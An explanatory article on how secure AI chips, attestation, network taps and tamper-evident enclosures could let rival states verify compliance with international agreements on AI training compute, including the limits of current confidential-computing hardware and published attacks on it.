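# Secure AI chips and trusted computing infrastructure for verifying AI agreements

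## What has to be verified, and against whom

Secure AI chips and trusted computing infrastructure are proposed hardware that could let one state check how another uses its AI chips without seeing the models, data or code that run on them. The proposals come from research on international agreements on advanced AI. A government has little reason to restrain its own AI programme if it cannot tell whether its rivals are restraining theirs, and satellite images of a data centre do not show what its chips are computing.

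Researchers focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and take up almost no space, whereas training a leading model ties up thousands of specialised processors and uses a lot of power. The EU's AI Act already puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications). A 2023 US executive order required reports above a compute threshold until it was revoked in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years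 of serious effort.

### Two rivals and a threshold

Two rival states, each with its own AI companies and its own chips on its own soil, might agree that a developer must declare any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the resulting model must go through agreed safety tests before wide release. One test might measure how much the model helps a novice to make a biological weapon. A training run at the threshold would take about 2,900 chips 100 days if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100.

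The Prover is the party whose chips and AI work are examined, and the Verifier is the party that examines them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. In the example, each state is the Prover for its own chips and the Verifier for its rival's. A joint body could also do the verifying, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for a worst case in which the Prover government colludes with all its domestic companies to cheat and the Verifier government colludes with all of its own to steal.

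Neither state will simply give the other full access to its data centres, because it fears theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. Training code and data are nearly as valuable. The location of a data centre is much less sensitive; Baker and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The Verifier also has to keep its test questions secret, because a Prover who saw them in advance could prepare a model to pass them. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, and it gets worse when armies and intelligence agencies use the same kind of chip for their own work.

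Baker and colleagues give several reasons why signing up for the rival's public chatbot and testing it, though much cheaper, is not enough. The tester would learn nothing about systems that a state keeps to itself, a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and serve special answers, and answers alone do not show how the model was developed.

### The machines, and two pieces of cryptography

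An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. High-bandwidth memory, beside it in the same package, holds the weights and intermediate results the chip is using. A server is a computer with several accelerators, one or two ordinary processors to direct them, and network cards that exchange data with other machines. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a cluster is many racks connected by a fast network.

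*Part II* of a series on hardware-backed guarantees for AI (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 accelerators. Each of its server trays contains four accelerators, two ordinary processors and four network cards. Very fast links connect the accelerators within the rack, the network cards carry traffic to other racks, and a separate network leads to storage and the internet. A cluster of 2,900 accelerators would fill about forty such racks, so a run on that scale has to send data through the network cards, where a device could record it, while a job small enough for one rack does not have to.

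Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Whoever controls the firmware can control what the chip reports about itself. Secure boot limits who has that control by allowing the chip to start only with system software that an approved party, normally the manufacturer, has signed.

Signing a message here means using a private key to compute a string, called a digital signature, from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different hash. If the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

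Together, hashes and signatures let the Prover commit to a secret without revealing it. When a training run ends, the Prover hashes the weights, signs the hash and gives it to the Verifier, who learns nothing useful about the model from it. A year later, the Prover loads the weights into a computer that both sides trust. The computer recomputes the hash and compares it with the one on record, so the Prover cannot substitute a less dangerous model undetected. The systems proposed by Cankaya and by Harack and colleagues both rely on commitments of this kind.

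A commitment fixes the contents of a file but does not establish that the chips ever used it. A Prover could commit to a harmless model and run a different one. Showing that the chips used the committed file requires evidence from the hardware, either collected from outside the chip or provided through attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software loaded on it.

### Four claims to check

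Baker and colleagues break the Verifier's job into four subgoals. In the example they look like this:

- 1A, accurate declarations. The Prover declares that certain code and data, and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, produced a certain model. The Verifier checks that they did.
- 1B, required properties. Granted that the declaration is accurate, the Verifier checks that the model passes the agreed tests, or that its training data contain nothing the agreement forbids.
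- 2A, compute accounting. The Prover's known clusters could have done a certain amount of computing over the year. The Verifier checks that the declared work adds up to it, with no room left for a large undeclared run.
- 2B, no hidden clusters. The Verifier checks that the Prover has no large collection of chips outside the declared sites.

If all four claims are true, no large violation can have taken place. But a cheat needs only one way through and will pick the easiest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the four detection probabilities. If that probability is 95% for three subgoals and 20% for the fourth, the regime has about a 20% chance of catching a violation. A Prover might also split the violation, doing part of a run on unaccounted time in a declared cluster and the rest on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this. If the Verifier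 looks for undeclared work above 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in each place, two pieces that both escape notice cannot add up to 10²⁵ FLOP.

Few technical proposals cover the whole list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for instance, offers raw evidence of what a cluster did, which a Verifier could use for 1A and 1B, but it leaves hidden clusters out of scope.

Sources disagree about how detailed the evidence must be. Cankaya holds that aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and use, will not catch covert development, and wants records that identify every pass of data through a model. The agreement's FLOP threshold only determines which runs the developer must declare. Its testing rule also requires the model in service to be the model that passed, which a FLOP total cannot show. Even this modest agreement therefore needs some evidence about individual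 workloads, though perhaps only for a random sample.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues then group the possible methods into six layers. In principle, a complete version of any one layer would cover all four subgoals, and using several together would give redundancy.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Depends on secure hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The AI chips log and sign a record of their own work | Yes: the AI chips themselves |
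| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declarations | Yes: the taps and the computers that analyse their records |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power draw and similar signals; trusted computers rerun samples of declared work | Yes: the sensors and the trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | No |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | No |
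| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted communications and cyber operations | No |

The three layers that rely on people could start soon, since they need little new technology. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The three hardware layers could provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three until research makes substantial progress.

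### Three attackers

Ansari sorts attackers by resources into companies, non-state groups and nation states. For choosing protections, it is more useful to sort them by what they can access and whether they would mind being discovered.

A remote attacker works through software alone. This could be a hacker, a company that rents chips from a cloud provider, or a Prover's engineer who has a login but never opens a server. The attacker looks for bugs in the firmware or disguises a workload so that the checking software misidentifies it. A sealed case doesn't prevent these attacks. The protections are secure boot, prompt updates, and checking code short enough for outsiders to review thoroughly. Remote attacks are dangerous because a flaw in one chip's firmware is present in every chip with the same version, so the same attack can be repeated across all of them.

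A covert attacker owns the machines and is willing to open them, but wants to look compliant. Cryptographers have a standard model of this opponent, which Cankaya applies to treaties. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. The Verifier can raise *p* without making tampering impossible. It is enough that the hardware be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces, and that inspectors examine a random sample. Suppose a Prover with 100,000 chips alters 4,000 of them, and inspectors open 100 at random. The chance that they miss every altered chip is about 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only one time in four, the chance of escape rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The quality of the seal matters a good deal, then, and so does an honest count, because a chip that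 the Prover has reported lost cannot turn up in the sample.

Deterrence also weakens if the Prover can pass off every anomaly as a fault. Large clusters break down often. For example, Petrie and Aarne cite a 54-day Meta training run on 16,000 chips that had 466 interruptions, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. A Verifier who treated every glitch as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to prepare by testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing on how an investigation would proceed from an odd reading to a finding of error or malice.

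An open attacker tries to break the mechanism without caring who knows. Seals and inspections are useless against a state that has expelled the inspectors, so the hardware would have to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it detects the intrusion and erases its keys or disables the chip before the attacker gets through. Petrie and Aarne think this is necessary only where an agreement has to guarantee how the chips will be used in future; for verification alone, they consider tamper evidence sufficient. By that standard, the example agreement needs only tamper evidence, because it is concerned with which runs have already taken place, and a state that openly destroys the monitoring equipment reveals most of what its rival needed to know. The two states would need tamper-responsive hardware if they wanted chips that could not exceed a limit even after one of them left the agreement.

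### Why a state is the hardest opponent

Commercial chip security developed around opponents with limited access to the machine, such as criminals, who attack someone else's machine and are usually in a hurry, and cloud customers, who never see it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that designers do not typically build chip security to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas of a chip that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator, have the same weakness. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), current TEEs assume that the manufacturer is honest and that people with physical access will not attack. Neither assumption is safe between rival states, because the operator is the suspect and the manufacturer may answer to one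 of the two governments.

A state that owns its chips can take some of them to a laboratory and work on them for months. Cankaya warns that it can build a replica of the whole monitoring system, test attacks on it in secret, and then try only the successful ones on the real system. A state can also assign more people to the work than a company can. Petrie and Aarne compare Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees, with a covert state operation that might employ hundreds of specialists, or thousands if the state broke the agreement openly. An employee could report a company's cheating to the authorities, but in a state programme the authorities are the ones running it.

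Secrecy still limits what a state can do, since each extra chip or participant adds to the risk of exposure. Petrie and Aarne therefore set the standard as making the drawbacks of a violation outweigh its benefits. Ansari likewise argues for following the IAEA's model of making tampering evident rather than trying to make it impossible. Cankaya, however, doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee tamper evidence against a highly capable state, so he assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards will watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

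Guards cannot protect against a flaw that was in the hardware from the start. A state is unlikely to accept monitoring hardware that it did not help design, but helping with the design gives it an opportunity to weaken the hardware. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a participating state influencing the design of an enclosure to make it vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. They concede that such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out.

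## How a chip attests to its software, and how far the attestation can be trusted

Cloud companies already sell attestation. A hospital that rents a server may not want the cloud company to read its patient records, so chipmakers build trusted execution environments (TEEs) into their processors. The server can then send the hospital a signed report of the software running inside the TEE. The industry calls this Confidential Computing. A Verifier would use the same mechanism to learn what software the Prover has loaded on its chips. The hospital can usually assume that nobody will take the server apart, but the Verifier would have to consider that the Prover might.

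### From a fuse to a signed report

AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. One server can run many virtual machines under a controlling program called the hypervisor, which belongs to the operator. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), explains that the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and reports on what the virtual machine contains. Suppose the two rival states have agreed on a program that logs training jobs, and the Verifier wants to know whether a particular server has started it.

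Attestation starts with secret values that AMD burns into fuses on each processor at the factory. No software can read them. A small separate processor on the same silicon, the AMD Secure Processor, combines these secrets with the current firmware's version numbers in a one-way function to produce a private signing key. Every chip therefore has its own key, which changes whenever the firmware version changes. Someone who stole the key for one version could not calculate the key for another.

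When the server powers up, the Secure Processor starts before the main processor cores. Secure boot protects this stage, so the Prover cannot swap in firmware that signs false reports.

The Secure Processor then hashes the virtual machine's starting software as it loads it into memory, one 4-kilobyte page at a time. Each result feeds into the next:

*d*ₙ = H(*d*ₙ₋₁, H(*page*ₙ), *address*ₙ, *type*ₙ, *permissions*ₙ),

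where H is a standard hash function and *d* is the running result. The final value therefore depends on the order in which the pages load as well as on their contents. Engineers call the final value the measurement. It covers the virtual machine's boot firmware, the core of its operating system, a small set of initial files, the start-up command and the state in which the processor begins. It does not cover anything that arrives later from a disk or a network, which is how training code, data and model weights normally arrive. The measured software can extend the chain by hashing each later file before opening it, but then the Verifier is relying on that software to do so.

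The virtual machine can now request a report, and the request can carry 64 bytes of extra data. The Secure Processor creates and signs a file of about a kilobyte that contains these bytes, the measurement, the firmware versions, the chip's identity number and the security settings. The Verifier can rule out old reports by sending a random number for the virtual machine to include in the extra bytes, since only a report made afterwards can contain that number. The extra bytes can also hold the hash of an encryption key, which ties the Verifier's connection to that particular virtual machine.

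The Verifier can rely on a signature only if it knows that the key belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD vouches for the key with certificates, which are public keys signed by more senior keys. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and the family key signs a certificate for each chip at each firmware version. The Verifier downloads the certificates from AMD but should keep its own copy of the root key, because otherwise someone who controls the network could supply a fake one.

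The Verifier checks that the certificates lead up to the root, that AMD has not revoked them and that the signature matches the report. These checks show only that a genuine chip produced the report. The Verifier still has to check in the report itself that the measurement equals the value for the agreed program, the firmware is recent enough, the random number matches and the debugging setting is off.

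The Verifier also needs to know the expected measurement in advance. In the example, engineers from both states would compile the logging program separately and compare hashes before any server ran it. Their compiled files must be identical byte for byte, and a single timestamp left by a compiler is enough to make the hashes differ. AMD's design also lets the software's owner sign the expected measurement beforehand, in which case the Secure Processor will not finish launching software with a different measurement.

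### Adding the accelerators

The AI work runs on accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, which need their own attestation reports. Nvidia introduced Confidential Computing for its GPUs with the H100. It publishes only outlines of how the system works and keeps most of the software closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the details in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They altered the open parts of Nvidia's driver to record what it sent to the chip, intercepted calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

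The H100 follows much the same sequence as the AMD processor. Nvidia burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture, and the chip derives another key from it to sign the reports. A small security processor on the GPU checks Nvidia's signature on the remaining firmware before starting it. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors produces the report, because an Nvidia talk and the patents differ on this. They consider the difference harmless because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, but engineers working for a rival government would probably still want to know which one it is.

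To run in this mode, a GPU needs a processor that has a TEE, such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside the protected virtual machine, first carry out a handshake that gives them a shared secret, from which they derive keys for each kind of traffic. Data for the GPU is encrypted before it leaves the virtual machine. It then passes through a staging area in ordinary memory and across the link between processor and GPU, where anyone tapping the link sees only ciphertext, and is decrypted only inside a protected region of the GPU.

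The Verifier receives the two sets of evidence together. In the cluster design described in *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), the GPU's evidence is part of a combined report for the server, and the rest of the report depends on the processor. A break in the processor's TEE can therefore make the GPU's attestation untrustworthy too, even if Nvidia has made no mistake.

### What current products can attest

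Confidential Computing on the H100 did not protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A confidential job that used several GPUs had to either send its data through the host computer or reserve the whole group of connected GPUs so that nobody else shared the links. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell chips encrypt their high-bandwidth memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100 does, although no cloud provider then offered a B100 in confidential mode for testing. Yin and Wang (2026), who worked on the later B300, write in *The Serialized Bridge* that the memory is protected by a firewall and not encrypted. They cite Gu and colleagues, who had studied only the H100, so the question remains unsettled. A firewall is enough to keep other software out, but encryption would also hinder someone who had opened the package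 and reached the memory itself.

The operator can divide a server of eight B300s into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes a second between the GPUs in a two-GPU group. A four-GPU group started and reported healthy links, but software problems kept them from running calculations on groups of four or eight. They also found that no attestation report covers the program that sets up the NVLink connections, which runs on the host, outside the protected area, or the routing tables it writes into the switches. A Verifier would therefore have to trust the Prover about both, as a cloud customer has to trust the cloud company.

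Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, did run jobs on all eight GPUs of a B200 server. Neither study went beyond one server, whereas the training run in the example needs about 2,900 chips, or more than 360 such servers, exchanging data for 100 days. Normally a network card reads GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data going to a GPU in another server has to pass through both servers' host processors, using the slow encrypted staging area. They did not measure the delay. A new industry standard, TDISP, would let the protected virtual machine admit GPUs and network cards directly, which would restore direct access to GPU memory, but their system did not yet have the hardware and driver support it requires.

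If one of the two states is China, many of the chips will be Chinese. Baker and colleagues list Huawei with Nvidia, Google and Graphcore among the designers that have implemented or announced Confidential Computing for AI chips. The list does not separate finished products from plans, so it is weak evidence that Huawei chips already in data centres could produce a usable report. The Verifier also could not use Nvidia's certificates to check a Huawei chip. It would need Huawei's root key, a way to interpret the chip's reports, and some reason to believe a manufacturer that may answer to the Prover.

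### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs on the same B200 server with Confidential Computing on and off. Their company, Confidential.ai, sells the technology, and they assumed it was secure without testing it. The table shows the slowdown as lost output for serving a model (answering users' requests) and as extra time per step for training.

| Work | Cost of Confidential Computing |
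|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Serving on one GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs with 8-bit arithmetic | 24% |

In confidential mode, GPUs do arithmetic at almost full speed. The delay comes from moving commands and data between chips. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, standard software issued about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added more than 2 milliseconds per step. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Standard software also copies results back to the processor while the GPU starts the next step, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Patches have largely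 fixed this problem too.

GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink. Encryption slows these exchanges by about 10%, and patches can't remove this slowdown. Training slows proportionally more with 8-bit arithmetic because the calculations finish sooner and the exchanges take up a larger share of each step.

Yin and Wang of Phala, another vendor, measured a 13–27% loss of output on the B300 with ordinary software. Matrix multiplication, the bulk of the work in a large model, ran at 99.8% of normal speed, and changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in their main test. Most of their figures come from single runs, but the two companies agree about where the time is lost, which makes that explanation more convincing than either company's figure for the overall loss.

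At a 13% penalty, the 100-day run would take 113 days. Two governments that wanted an agreement could probably accept that delay. The penalty on traffic between servers has not been measured and might be much larger.

Confidential mode also disables Nvidia's tools for tracing individual GPU programs, to prevent leaks. An agreed logging program would therefore need another way to record what the GPU runs.

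### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report from an AMD server shows that a genuine AMD processor, with known firmware, started a virtual machine from a known set of bytes, but not that the code is correct. If the agreed logging program has a bug that lets some jobs run unrecorded, the logs will be wrong even though every server produces a valid report. The AMD primer by Asad and colleagues also warns that a report describes the virtual machine only at launch, so it cannot show whether someone has broken into it since.

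Attestation provides a basis for checking declarations under the example agreement, but does not check them by itself. To show that particular code and data produced a particular model, the attested software would have to monitor the computation and sign a record of it, called a workload certificate.

Attestation reports also don't show what a chip does between them. Gu and colleagues found that confidential mode on the H100 can be switched on or off, with the change taking effect when the GPU next resets. A Prover could attest on Monday, switch the mode off for an undeclared job on Tuesday, and attest again on Wednesday, and both reports would be valid. The Prover can also decline to send a report, since neither AMD nor Nvidia promises that a protected machine will stay available. Baker and colleagues therefore want secure boot that the Prover cannot secretly turn off, and records that account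 for all of a chip's time.

Attestation is better suited to the agreement's safety tests, where each side has a secret to protect. The Prover encrypts its model, the Verifier encrypts its test questions, and they release the keys only to a program that both have read and that runs in an attested TEE. The Prover can limit the program's output to a pass or a fail, so the Verifier can learn very little about the weights. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted such confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the privacy-software organisation OpenMined. But the pilot was voluntary, so Anthropic had little reason to attack the hardware, while a state with a dangerous model to hide would have a strong reason to.

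### Attackers the vendors leave out

AMD's design treats the operator's software as untrusted but relies on whoever houses the running machine not to tamper with the silicon. In a commercial cloud, one company usually does both jobs. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the design trusts that company in one role and not in the other. This makes some sense for a cloud company, which would lose customers if its staff attacked their machines. A Prover state also fills both roles, but the Verifier has to suspect it in both.

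AMD's threat model excludes physical attacks that tap the connection between processor and memory, probe the memory chips, disturb the supply voltage or open the processor's package. It also excludes side channels, which leak information through timing and similar traces. Nvidia's model covers somewhat more of what an operator might try. Gu and colleagues include an attacker who records or alters traffic between processor and GPU, replaces the GPU's firmware or pulls the card out of the server. They exclude one who opens the GPU package to probe its wiring or memory. That work is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but a state with tens of thousands of chips can lose a few while learning how to do it.

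Several published breaks show how much these exclusions matter:

- TEE.fail (2025) gave researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, who had physical access and equipment costing under $1,000, secret keys from current Intel and AMD TEEs and a way to defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation, as reported in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.
- WireTap (2025) broke the confidentiality of protected data on servers with an older type of memory, and also needed physical access.
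- Battering RAM (2025) extracted secrets from TEEs on servers with the same older memory, again with physical access.
- On AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, an attack through software alone recovered the secret behind the signing keys, which made it possible to forge reports.

More breaks have come from software. The 2026 conference version of Gu and colleagues' paper cites a dozen papers from 2022 to 2026 on flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, and AMD patched the one that allowed access to its signing secret.

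Intel and AMD responded to the physical attacks with advisories. According to SecurityWeek, both companies said their products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access.

TEE.fail is especially serious for an agreement because it lets the Prover steal an attestation key. With that key, the Prover could sign a report that the agreed logging program was running while the GPUs did something else, and the report would pass every check described above. The damage is limited, unlike that from a software attack, because each key belongs to one chip. If the Verifier keeps a register of chips and demands a report from every server, a Prover who wants 2,900 GPUs free of the logging program has to tamper with more than 360 servers by hand.

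### Repairs, and a way to vouch for the building

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to a shared weakness. Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place, under the same key, always produces the same ciphertext, and someone watching the memory can learn from the repetitions. Varying the encryption with every write would remove the repetitions. Intel once sold a TEE for consumer processors that did this and resisted this class of attack, but discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. Reviving this approach would require a new encryption engine inside the processor, which would not help machines already installed, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

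How far an attestation can be trusted also depends on where the signing key is kept. Intel's TEEs hold the attestation key in main memory, so whoever can read the memory can forge reports. AMD's Secure Processor makes the signatures itself, which prevents this attack. TEE.fail still recovered other keys from AMD machines, even with a newer AMD feature switched on that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. The feature works against software but doesn't stop a device attached to the memory, because the device doesn't go through the hypervisor.

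AMD has begun to respond to some physical attacks. After researchers published one called BadRAM in 2024, AMD added a memory check at start-up, and the attestation report now records whether the check was completed. The newest report format also lists which security fixes were active at launch and which are active now. A Verifier could refuse any server that lacked these fixes, which would encourage prompt updates but would not help with a flaw that has no fix.

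TEE Anchor addresses the simpler question of who looks after the machine. An organisation that guards its servers well reads each processor's permanent identity number and signs a certificate for it. A Verifier carries out the normal attestation, then checks that the number in the report matches one the organisation has certified. An attacker can't pass off a compromised machine elsewhere as one of the guarded servers, because its number won't match. In Sakurai's prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The organisation can withdraw a certificate as soon as a server is sold or compromised, without waiting for the chipmaker.

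AMD and Intel have similar schemes. AMD's VLEK gives registered cloud companies their own signing keys, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let owners sign for their machines. Each works only with its maker's processors, while Sakurai's prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although Arm support was tested in emulation because production hardware wasn't available. Supporting all three would help a Verifier who has to deal with several suppliers.

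TEE Anchor's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the Prover were the organisation, its certificates would be worthless, because the Prover itself could be the attacker. The proposal could help in an agreement only if a joint body, or guards from both sides, controlled the premises and the certificates. Even then, a certificate shows only that someone enrolled the machine, not that it is still on the premises, so the guards would need to notice when a machine left and revoke its certificate.

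### Why fast chips are hard to secure

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for the RAND paper, doubt that governments can easily get chipmakers to improve security. Customers buy AI chips for speed, which security features tend to reduce. One hardware specialist told the researchers that it is hard to persuade manufacturers to give up performance for security. Fixing a security problem can also delay the release of the whole chip, because the circuits that would verify the work are on the same product as the circuits that do it.

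The experts often recommended a separate, simple region of the chip used only for security, which would be easier to examine. According to Baker and colleagues, leading AI chips lack one, and hardware companies rarely invite outside laboratories to attack their designs before release. They cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security hardware. But they also note that iPhones have become much harder to break into since the early 2010s, so sustained effort can improve security, at least against opponents weaker than a state.

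Flaws in silicon are also expensive to correct, because a manufacturer can't rewrite a circuit in a chip it has already sold. It can update most firmware, but some is just as permanent. Baker and colleagues estimate that it would cost $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s, which is roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, by one estimate. Without a major effort, they expect on-chip verification to have unfixable design flaws, though they say existing features might prove secure enough.

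One proposed safeguard is to put cameras on the machines and compare the chip's report with other evidence, such as readings from network taps and power meters. A Prover who forged a report would then have to make the other evidence agree with it. If attestation and a second check each missed half of all violations, and their failures were independent, both would miss only a quarter. But the failures may not be independent, because a Prover with free access to the building could tamper with both the chips and the meters. Both kinds of evidence may therefore depend on the same locks and cameras.

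Guards also have to be in place before the Prover can copy a key, because inspectors who arrived after the copying would find an intact server with nothing attached to it. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset such secrets when they put a machine into service, which Intel's TEEs allow. On AMD's chips, a firmware update replaces the signing key but cannot replace the secret in the fuses, from which the chip derives every later key. For those chips, the joint body would need custody from the factory onwards, or good evidence that nobody had broken into them before it took custody.

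## Enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

In the TEE.fail attack, researchers stole attestation keys by attaching a device to a server's memory. A secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the chips and the parts they depend on, meant to stop anyone from doing this unnoticed or to make the attempt useless.

An enclosure can be tamper-evident, leaving traces of an attack for an inspector to find, or tamper-responsive, erasing keys or disabling the chip during the attack. Tamper-evident enclosures are useful only if someone inspects them, but Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect them to be quicker and simpler to build, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

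Baker and colleagues point out that chips which refused forbidden work, and which nobody could tamper with, would obey the agreement even in a hidden data centre that inspectors don't know about and so can't visit. Such chips would cover subgoal 2B, which seals and attestation reports do not. Baker and colleagues also warn of major technical challenges and serious tradeoffs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rates the feasibility of such chips as medium.

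### Seals and cameras

A seal is a tag, strip or coating meant to show visible damage if anyone opens the enclosure. Nuclear inspectors use seals together with cameras that record day and night. Petrie and Aarne think both would be fairly simple to adapt for data centres, since most already have cameras.

A seal detects an opening only at the place it covers, so it misses a hole drilled elsewhere in the case, and it doesn't record when the opening happened. An attacker may also be able to lift a seal off intact or replace it with a copy. Petrie and Aarne cite research suggesting that people can defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed. Seals are harder to copy if each one has a random physical feature that inspectors photograph when they attach it. A printed serial number is not enough, because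 a forger can print the same one.

Adding layers to an enclosure can hide evidence of tampering as well as protect it. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for the company's security devices, describes a small module coated in epoxy resin inside a sealed case. Damage to the epoxy would be evidence of tampering, but the outer seal prevents anyone from inspecting it. Inspectors of a layered enclosure for AI hardware would have to either trust the outer seal or break it to check the inner layer.

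Cameras show who approached a machine and how long they stayed, but are worse at showing what a technician did inside it. A recording can be trusted only as much as the people who control the camera.

### Conductive meshes

A mesh is a long conducting track that zigzags through the wall of the enclosure. A circuit inside measures the track's resistance, or its capacitance (how much electric charge it holds at a given voltage), and compares the result with a stored value. Drilling through the wall cuts the track or joins two parts of it, which changes the reading.

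*Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how IBM improved the idea over about fifteen years. A design from the mid-1980s had loops of fine wire set in epoxy. An attacker could slowly wear away the epoxy until the wires showed, then connect a bypass around them. IBM's later 4758 processor had four overlapping zigzag patterns in a plastic sheet, surrounded by a chemically similar material so that an attacker had trouble even finding the patterns. Anderson and his students studied the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware.

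A mesh only detects attacks that disturb the track. Lasers, radiation and irregular supply voltages can affect a chip without breaking anything, and extreme cold makes memory keep its contents for seconds or minutes after the power goes off, which gives an attacker time to reach the keys. Designers therefore add sensors for these conditions. Petrie and Aarne suggest distributing the sensors and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't stop it by disabling a single part.

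The sensors also need continuous power, usually from a battery. Anderson considers it straightforward to get through an unpowered mesh on a chip's surface with a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and deposit material at a scale of tens of nanometres. Laboratories rent these machines out for about $100 an hour, so a state could afford the equipment, but the hours of skilled work needed for each chip might still hold it back.

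### Radio waves inside the case

A mesh has to cover every surface, which is awkward for a whole server. Staat and colleagues, in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), proposed putting two antennas inside the case and measuring how radio waves travel between them. The waves bounce off everything inside, so moving or adding an object changes the signal. The system records a reference measurement *H*₀ while the case is known to be intact, and raises an alarm if a later measurement *H* satisfies

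distance(*H*, *H*₀) > *T*,

where *T* is a threshold that the designers choose. A low threshold catches smaller intrusions but also causes more false alarms.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of radio-based tamper detection on a working desktop computer. A robot pushed a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through each of 250 holes in the lid, to a depth of 2 centimetres. Measurements across a 7-gigahertz range of frequencies detected every insertion. But using such a wide range can break radio regulations, and with a range of only 20 megahertz the system missed 77% of the insertions.

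A single cooling fan also made the system much less reliable. In another narrow-band test with the fan off, the system missed about 24% of the needles and raised no false alarms. With the fan on and the same threshold, 83% of the measurements of the untouched computer set off the alarm. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of the needles.

To cancel the fan's effect, the researchers used a panel of 64 small adjustable reflectors. After they tuned it, the system missed only 23% of the needles with the fan running and again raised no false alarms.

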